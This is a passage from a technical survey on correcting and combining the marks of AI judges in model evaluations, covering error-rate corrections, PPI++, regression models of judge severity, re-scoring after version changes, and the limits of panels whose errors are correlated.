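DeepSeek-V3's verdicts on university proofs, from the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, provide an example. It passed 72.2% of the proofs. It rejected 12.3% of the good ones, so q₁ is 0.877, and passed 39.6% of the bad ones, so q₀ is 0.604. The corrected pass rate is

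(0.722 + 0.604 − 1) / (0.877 + 0.604 − 1) = 0.326 / 0.481 = 0.678

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, which differs from the corrected pass rate by only 0.1 points, due to rounding. This match is circular because the error rates used in the correction come from the same proofs as the pass rate. A real test would estimate the error rates on some proofs and correct the pass rate on others.

The error-rate formula works better than a constant offset when candidates differ in quality. Suppose the experts would pass 30% of a weak model's proofs. With the same error rates, DeepSeek-V3 would pass 54.0%. Subtracting the 4.5 points by which it was too lenient on the original proofs gives 49.5%, but the error-rate formula gives the correct 30%. At these error rates, DeepSeek-V3 is too lenient overall on candidates whose true pass rate is below 76% and too harsh on those above it. In simulations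 by Lee and colleagues, a constant offset became biased when the anchors and the new answers had different pass rates, while the error-rate formula stayed accurate as long as the error rates were the same.

The error rates may well differ in another field. DeepSeek-V3 was harsher than the experts in complex analysis, but in its most lenient field its scores averaged 0.20 above theirs. Suppose that in a new field experts would pass half the proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 passes 95% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Its pass rate would be 77.5%, and correcting this with the old error rates gives 78.8%, further from the true 50%.

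Severity was just as unstable in the essay audit. The judges' severity changed by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human marks between the Portuguese and the English essays. It changed by −0.79 to +0.41 when the judges gave the same Portuguese essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones. Evaluators therefore need new anchors when they change the rubric's form, even if the essays are of the same kind.

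### The cost of having few human marks

A corrected score is uncertain because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge marks, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good anchors. Having the judge mark more answers shrinks only the first term. When the judge is poor at telling good answers from bad, the denominator is small, which makes all three terms larger.

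With DeepSeek-V3's error rates, 1,300 new proofs and 100 anchors of each kind, the 95% interval extends about 12 points either side of 67.8%. With unlimited new proofs, it would still extend 11 points. The estimate would be more precise if the experts marked 200 proofs chosen at random and ignored the judge, with an interval extending only 6.5 points either side.

The correction improves on the human marks alone only if the judge is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for this, which implies that a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right more than 85% of the time, even with unlimited verdicts. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

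Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 anchors produce an interval less than 10 points wide. That anchor count is a poor guide for most evaluations, because the corrected score in the example is zero and the interval can't extend below zero.

### One correction for several candidates

Evaluators can save human marks by using the same error rates for every candidate, but such a correction can never change a ranking. If A and B share the same error rates, A's corrected lead is

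θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For any judge that does better than chance, this correction increases every lead by the same factor. If the judge has put the wrong candidate ahead, the correction increases that candidate's lead.

Fiedler (2026) shows this happening in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting with shared error rates widened that deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with q₀ + q₁ − 1 at 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model did not solve the problem, because the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53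 points ahead.

Another method, PPI++, gave the right order. It estimates a candidate's score as

H + λ·(p − J)

H and J are the average human and judge marks for the anchors, which must be the candidate's own answers, and p is the judge's average mark for the candidate's other answers. Setting λ = 1 gives the constant offset. The method chooses λ to minimise the estimate's variance, so if the judge's marks don't separate right answers from wrong ones, λ is near 0 and the estimate relies on the human marks. PPI++ put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. Gemma did lead, but by 4.8 points, which is outside that interval.

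Fiedler recommends reporting q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each candidate, with its uncertainty, before trusting any correction. This check can miss problems when candidates are close. The two models were almost tied on the mathematics questions, and their values of q₀ + q₁ − 1 did not clearly differ with Mistral Large as the judge. Yet correcting their scores with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

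### Correcting partial credit with a confusion matrix

Two error rates are not enough when answers can get partial credit, so Lee and colleagues extend their formula with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each mark to answers with each human mark. The invented example below has three possible marks. Each column shows how the judge marked the answers that received the human mark at the top.

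| Judge's mark | Human mark 0 | Human mark 0.5 | Human mark 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average credit | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

Suppose people would give zero to 30% of the answers, half marks to 30% and full marks to 40%. The judge would then give these marks to 27%, 25% and 48%, so its average is 0.605 instead of 0.55. If M is the matrix without the bottom row, θ the list of human shares and p the list of the judge's shares, then

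p = M·θ, so θ = M⁻¹·p

Multiplying the judge's shares by the inverse matrix recovers 30%, 30% and 40%. This again assumes that the judge treats answers with a given human mark the same way in the anchors and the new answers.

The bottom row shows how this extends the formula f + c·h. The judge's c for partly correct answers is 0.65, but it also gives some credit to wholly wrong answers and less than full credit to some fully correct ones, which the simpler formula doesn't account for. The correction fails if two columns are identical. For example, if a judge treats partly correct answers exactly like fully correct ones, its scores can't show how many there are of each.

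Pass/fail marking has two rates to estimate, but a three-mark scale has six and a six-mark scale has 30. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that overused the middle of a six-mark scale, with 1,000 answers and 200 anchors. The judge gave a "weak accept" to 312 answers on average, when 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced that count to 265.

The averages are taken over ten simulations, so they don't show how much a single corrected result varies. The standard errors imply that the corrected count for "weak reject" had a standard deviation of about 37 answers across simulations, while the uncorrected count was only 22 too high on average. For that mark, an evaluator with one set of 200 anchors would usually do better without the correction. Merging rare marks, or assuming that the judge only confuses neighbouring ones, would reduce the number of rates to estimate.

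### Regression models of judge effects

A regression model can estimate a judge's severity, the candidates' quality and any favouritism at the same time. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present such a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. For marks on an ordered scale, it uses ordered logistic regression:

log[P(mark ≤ j) / P(mark > j)] = c_j − φ

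φ = β₀ + β_grader + β_candidate + β_grader,candidate

φ places the answer on a continuous scale, which the cutpoints c_j divide into marks. β₀ is the overall average, β_grader is the leniency of the human or AI grader, and β_candidate is the quality of the candidate. The last term is the interaction between grader and candidate, which captures favouritism. Like the Rasch model, this measures severity in logits.

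To use the framework, evaluators have people and AI judges mark the same answers. They then fit the model with and without a term such as β_grader. If the term improves the predictions, they check whether its interval excludes zero, then simulate marks from the model to express the effect in points. With several graders, the model assumes that the people's effects vary around one average and the AI judges' effects around another. It can then estimate the effect of a grader with few marks partly from the other graders of the same kind.

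The framework can also show how much disagreement comes from severity alone. Dubois and colleagues subtracted each grader's effect from φ, simulated new marks and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement. Alpha rose from below zero to a much higher value, so most of the disagreement in their example came from differences in severity. All of their examples use simulated data, so they show that the model can detect such effects, but not how large the effects are in real judges.

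The model shown here gives every grader the same cutpoints, so a judge can shift the scale but not use its steps differently. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, relax this with the graded response model:

P(mark ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, β_k is the threshold for mark k, and α is the discrimination, or how sharply the marks rise with quality. Each wording of the judge's prompt has its own α and thresholds.

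Choi and colleagues compare the judge's quality estimates with those from human marks. If the two have a similar range but their distributions are far apart, they conclude that the judge is systematically stricter or more lenient. This conclusion is doubtful if they fit the model to each set of marks separately, as their formulas suggest. The model assumes that quality averages zero in each set, so consistent strictness or leniency would shift the thresholds rather than the quality estimates. Comparing distributions also ignores which answer received which estimate, so even a judge that ranked the answers in reverse could match the human distribution perfectly.

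### Re-scoring anchors after a version change

A calibration may fail when the judge changes version. Evaluators can check by having the new version re-mark the anchors and comparing its marks with the old version's saved marks. In the essay audit, a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce, detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time with 20 essays. The smallest change, 19 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, needed about 100 essays. False alarms occurred in 4% to 6% of tests.

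For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d points, the number of anchors needed is roughly

8·(s/d)²

where s is now the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions' marks for an essay. In the audit, s ranged from 47 to 104 points. Detecting a shift of 50 points would take about 35 essays even with the largest s, while a shift of 10 points would take about 177 with the smallest.

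Monitoring agreement with human marks is less efficient. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point change between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 only 77% of the time.

Giving each version its own offset, based on 100 anchors, reduced the false 133-point decline to 0.1 points on average. In a single use, the remaining error would be within 13 points 95% of the time. This is more precise than either version's calibration to the human standard, probably because chance variation in the human marks affects both offsets equally and cancels out.

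### Averages, single marks and rankings

Calibration can remove most of the gap between two judges' average scores if the anchors resemble the new answers. With 100 anchors and s = 159, each essay judge's offset has a standard error of 16 points, which is small compared with the 219-point gap between the harshest and the most lenient judge.

Calibration does much less for single marks. Even the best straight-line correction leaves an error of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the human marks, where r is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks. This is 87% of the standard deviation when r is 0.5 and 44% when r is 0.9. More anchors cannot reduce it further, though a better judge or a more detailed answer key might. Some of the error also comes from the human marks. If 30% of their variance is luck, as assumed earlier for the Portuguese essays, even a perfect judge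 would differ from them by about 99 points, compared with 154 for the calibrated judges.

Correcting a ranking takes many more human marks, because each candidate needs its own anchors. Suppose the difference between the judge's mark and the human mark has a standard deviation of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 anchors for each of two candidates, and independent errors, the correction to the lead has a standard error of 5.7 points. Halving that error takes 400 anchors per candidate, which is still far too few to confirm a lead of one or two points.

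Calibration also can't settle how much credit a partly correct answer deserves when experts disagree. It moves the judge's marks towards those of whichever experts supplied the anchor marks, so evaluators have to choose a marking standard before they calibrate.

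## Whether a panel of judges does better than one

Calibration needs human marks, which are expensive, so some evaluators use a panel instead. Several AI judges mark the same answer, and a rule combines their marks. This cancels errors that the judges make independently, but not errors they share.

### How panels combine their marks

The simplest way to combine the judges' marks is to average them. A common variant takes the median (the middle mark), so that one unusually strict or lenient judge has little influence. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses the median of three judges, or the mean of two when it has excluded a judge from the candidate's own company. On two parts of the test, using the mean instead of the median would change more than half of the three-judge scores by over 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

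In a majority vote, each judge passes or fails an answer, and the more common verdict wins. A stricter rule accepts an answer only if every judge passes it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies this rule to AI-written database queries, where safety matters more than accepting every good query.

Judges can also discuss an answer before they mark it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes CodeVisionary, a system in which AI agents each write a report with a score and then negotiate a consensus. Finally, evaluators can accept the panel's mark when the judges agree and send the other answers to a human expert.

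The table applies these rules to two partly correct answers, with a pass mark of 0.5. It leaves out discussion because the outcome depends on which judge changes its score.

| Protocol | Answer marked 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 | Answer marked 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Majority vote | Pass | Pass |
| Unanimous vote | Fail | Fail |
| Expert decides if marks differ by more than 0.3 | 0.50 (average) | Expert's mark |

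The average shows that the panel thinks the second answer is better, but either kind of vote treats the two answers alike.

A vote can also exaggerate how lenient or strict the judges are. Suppose three judges each independently pass 70% of partly correct answers. Averaging their verdicts keeps c, the credit for a partly correct answer, at 0.70. A majority vote raises it to 0.78, and requiring a unanimous vote lowers it to 0.34. With the same verdicts, a candidate with 40% fully correct and 30% partly correct answers would score 61% by averaging, 64% by majority vote or 50% by unanimous vote.

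Pass/fail votes can hide large differences over partial credit. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a proof passed only if three cheap judges all passed it. On 1,000 proofs, this rule failed 76 that a human grader had passed and passed 45 that the grader had failed. GPT-5.5 re-marked 25 of those 45 and agreed with the human that 15 should fail. But it gave those 15 only 0 or 1 point, and its marks differed from the human's by 2.9 points on average.

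### How shared errors limit an average

Suppose the errors of each of k judges have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors has k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

More judges shrink only the second part. The table shows how much of a single judge's error variance remains.

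| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.39 | 59% | 46% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 97% | 96% | 95% |

If the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0.6, averaging three judges leaves 73% of a single judge's error variance, so the typical error falls by only 14%. Adding more judges cannot bring the variance below 60% of a single judge's.

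Running one judge several times helps even less. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* that averaging repeated runs reduces only the random part of the judge's errors. They also found that in-between verdicts such as "partial" were among the least repeatable, so repeated runs may help more with partly correct answers than with clearly right or wrong ones.

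The variance formula describes how errors scatter around their average. Adding judges does not shrink the average error, or bias. A panel's bias is the average of its members' biases, so the choice of members sets the level of the scores. In the audit of Portuguese essays, a panel of Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite would have scored essays 16 points below the human standard on average, while a panel of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Nova Lite would have scored them 161 points below it.

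Panels reduce the luck involved in choosing a judge. The essay judges' average marks had a standard deviation of 64 points, and for panels of three drawn at random from a large pool of such judges it would be 64/√3, or 37. But the panels' marks would still cluster around those of the average AI judge, which may be too strict or too lenient. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), five judges marked seven sets of answers on graded scales. On six of the sets, every judge scored below the reference labels, so no average of their scores could have matched the labels.

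### Three small judges against GPT-4

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They combined three small models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared them with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. On questions with reference answers, the panel voted on whether a response was correct. For comparisons of chatbot responses, they averaged the judges' scores, which ranged from 1 to 5, because three judges often produced no clear majority. The table shows agreement with human markers on three question sets, measured by Cohen's kappa.

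| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4, and its ranking of chatbots correlated better with the public's votes (0.917, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4). On harder questions that required several searches, the gap between the panel's scores and human scores varied less across candidates than any single judge's did. The standard deviation of that gap was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

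Much of the panel's lead over GPT-4 seems to come from the prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel also beat its own best member by only 0.014 and 0.004 on the first two sets, and Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on HotpotQA. The results support using a panel when nobody knows which judge is best, but they don't show that it improves much on a good single judge.

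### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine judges from seven companies overlap. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The variance formula can be turned into an effective number of independent votes:

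k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 67.5% for the average member and 71.8% for the best. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But finding the best judge requires human labels, and the best judge was not the same model on every dataset.

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies. The pair with the most correlated errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

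Some of this overlap may not be error. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed on, and judges who all chose the label favored by a large minority of people count as sharing a mistake. Disagreement among people can't explain all of the overlap, because even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. The tasks also had no partial credit, so correlations could differ on answers that can earn it.

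*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* audited eight judges and tested juries made by asking one model the same question several times. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, the errors of repeated votes correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Five votes from a Qwen3 model were therefore worth at most 1.05 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model at most 1.37.

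The smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is a poor test of juries because a judge that is right less than half the time would get worse with more independent votes, falling to 43.1% with five in this case. The full set of repeated-vote juries gives better evidence. On LLMBar, predictions for these juries were typically off by 7.8 points when they assumed independent votes, but by only 0.8 when they allowed for the measured correlation between votes. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have with independent votes.

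Switching to a better judge can help far more than adding votes. For example, moving from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B raised accuracy by 15 points. But only two of the audit's 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and both were for that step. Newer or larger judges were less affected by the order of the answers, but MiniMax M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. Each of the three comparison datasets also had a different best judge.

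The most accurate judges don't necessarily make the most accurate panel. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) replaced up to two members of panels made up of the five or seven most accurate judges. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were slightly more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strong judges had made many of the same errors. Choosing the replacements required labelled data.

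More elaborate ways of combining votes had little effect in Kohli's study. Excluding one unstable method, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when they could use the correct labels. Such methods may help more with graded scores. On Yelp reviews rated from 1 to 5, *VoirDire* (2026) combined scores from 11 open models with an average error of 0.51 points, compared with 0.69 for the best existing method.

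### Errors that escalation misses

Sending disagreements to an expert works only if judges disagree when they are wrong. In Kohli's main dataset, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. If experts had labelled the other 681 pairs correctly, errors would have fallen from 280 to 29, but the experts would have had to label 68% of the data.

Other systems escalate when a single judge reports low confidence, which fails if the judge is confidently wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 84 confident errors by a specialised judging model called Jev Choice. The median verdict of three language models repeated at least 82 of them, so a check for disagreement would probably have missed most of these errors too.

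A partly correct answer also never reaches the expert through escalation if every judge is equally generous with it. Evaluators can estimate how often this happens by sending the expert a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree.

### Consistency in panels and debates

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared panels with debates on 650 questions, each with six answers. Judges compared every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. A comparison counted as inconsistent if reversing the order changed which answer the judge preferred. The six answers to each question came from six models of very different ability in the easy set and from one model in the hard set.

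| Set-up | Inconsistent, easy set | Inconsistent, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Best member of the strong panel | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Strong panel | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best member of the weak panel | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Weak panel | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 4B alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 4B in debate | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 30B alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 30B in debate | 26.1% | 51.8% |

The panels were slightly more consistent than their best members. In the debates, one model played three roles, such as critic and scientist, and usually became much less consistent. The only improvement, for Qwen3 30B on the hard set, is doubtful because in the study's main results the same model was inconsistent on 41.3% of hard comparisons without debate, a lower rate than it had with debate.

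A judge can make the same mistake in both orders, so its verdicts may be consistent but wrong. The eight-judge audit measured the accuracy of debates between two judges, which ran for up to three rounds. Debating with a much stronger model, GLM-5.1, raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy by 24.3 points to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate gained nothing over using the stronger judge. Part of the rise may also be an artefact, because the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened.

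### Reliability of one mark and of an average

Lin had six cheap judges mark answers to exam questions, most of which had an official answer, and concluded that one judge is enough. Averaged over all possible panels, reliability was 0.923 with two judges and 0.922 with six. Mazumdar, Park and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *VideoFDB*. They had three judges score clips of video conversations from 0 to 5, and averaging their scores raised reliability from 0.63 to 0.84 for fluency, from 0.76 to 0.90 for conversational flow and from 0.50 to 0.75 for responding to visual cues.

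The two results don't conflict, because they use different statistics. Lin's intraclass correlation estimates the reliability of a single judge's mark, however many judges took part, so it should stay flat as the panel grows. Mazumdar and colleagues report the reliability of the panel's average. If r is the reliability of one judge, the reliability of an average of k judges is

k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

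With r at 0.63 and three judges, this gives 0.84, the figure in *VideoFDB*. With Lin's 0.922, it gives 0.96 for two judges and 0.99 for six. Averaging would therefore have improved reliability in Lin's study too, but only slightly. Lin's least reliable pair of cheap judges still reached 0.869, which supports Lin's view that a second judge protects against a poor first choice.

Neither figure shows that panels come closer to human marks. The formula counts anything the judges agree on as true quality, including errors they share. The sample also inflates the *VideoFDB* figures, because half the clips came from real human conversations and half from a random baseline, and the two kinds are easy to tell apart.

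### Rankings without human marks

Several judges might at least show which candidate is best when there are no human marks. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) sets out when this is possible. With pass/fail marking, two assumptions are enough. Constancy means that a judge has the same error rates for every candidate. Monotonicity means that it passes good answers more often than bad ones. In rearranged form, the pass-rate equation behind the error-rate correction is

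p = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)·θ

Here θ is the share of truly good answers, and q₁ and q₀ are the judge's accuracy on good and bad answers. Monotonicity means that q₀ + q₁ − 1 is positive, so a better candidate always has a higher pass rate. With enough answers, even one weak judge ranks the candidates correctly, but the size of each lead remains unknown.

Using several judges partly tests these assumptions. If two judges clearly rank the candidates differently, at least one of them violates constancy or monotonicity. Agreement doesn't prove the assumptions hold, since all the judges may be biased towards the same candidate. Self-preference violates constancy. The judge in Fiedler's biology example also violated it when it put the less accurate model ahead.

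When partial credit allows three or more possible marks, the same assumptions are no longer enough to determine the ranking. In this invented example, a judge gives two candidates zero, half or full marks, and two explanations fit its verdicts equally well.

| Candidate | Judge's zero, half and full marks | True score if the judge is accurate | True score if the judge gives full marks to 30% of partly correct answers |
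|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 10%, 50% | 0.550 | 0.529 |
| B | 25%, 35%, 40% | 0.575 | 0.500 |

Under the second explanation, half of B's answers are partly correct, and the judge has given full marks to some of these, amounting to 15% of all B's answers. Only 25% of B's answers are then fully correct, and A is the better candidate. Collecting more answers from each candidate would not show which explanation is right.

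Adding judges can help if their errors are independent once the true mark is known. A method Dawid and Skene published in 1979 assumes this independence and estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement. Kohli's judges did not meet this condition. The method lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on one dataset but raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another. *AGORA* (2026) applies a related idea to graded scores, giving more weight to judges it estimates to be reliable. Without human marks, such estimates depend on how the judges' scores relate to one another, so judges that share a bias can look reliable.

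*LLMs Judging LLMs* handles the uncertainty with Bayesian inference. Evaluators state how likely they think various kinds of judge error are, then check whether the ranking changes under other plausible assumptions.

### More judges or more human marks

An extra AI verdict costs almost nothing compared with a human one. Feng, Wang and colleagues estimate that the 19,500 comparisons in their test cost less than $7 with an inexpensive model and would cost about $82,000, or $4.20 per comparison, with human experts.

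On tasks where people legitimately disagree, adding more AI judges soon improves accuracy very little. Li and colleagues used 32 judges to estimate what share of people would choose each label on three language tasks. The panel was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task. Extrapolating to unlimited judges of the same kind raises that range only to 2.4 to 4.0, so asking five people would be more accurate than using any such panel.

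Human marks can correct a panel's scores when they are too high or too low on average, but adding judges with the same average bias can't. Suppose a panel is 5 points too lenient out of 100, and the difference between its mark and the human mark has a standard deviation of 25 points across answers. A correction based on 100 anchor answers marked by humans would have a standard error of 2.5 points, half the size of the bias.

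A panel can reduce the number of anchors needed, because its average mark varies less around the human mark than a single judge's does. With ρ at 0.6 and error-free human marks, a panel of three would need 73 anchors to match the precision of one judge with 100. Even a panel of unlimited size would need 60. According to Kohli, Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that when the judge is no more capable than the candidate, no correction method can reduce the human marks needed by more than half.

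An evaluator who needs accurate scores should therefore use two or three judges that make different errors and spend the rest of the budget on human marks. Larger panels make more sense when no human marks are available and each answer needs its own mark, as in feedback to students. In a benchmark with hundreds of answers, errors specific to individual answers mostly average out even with one judge.
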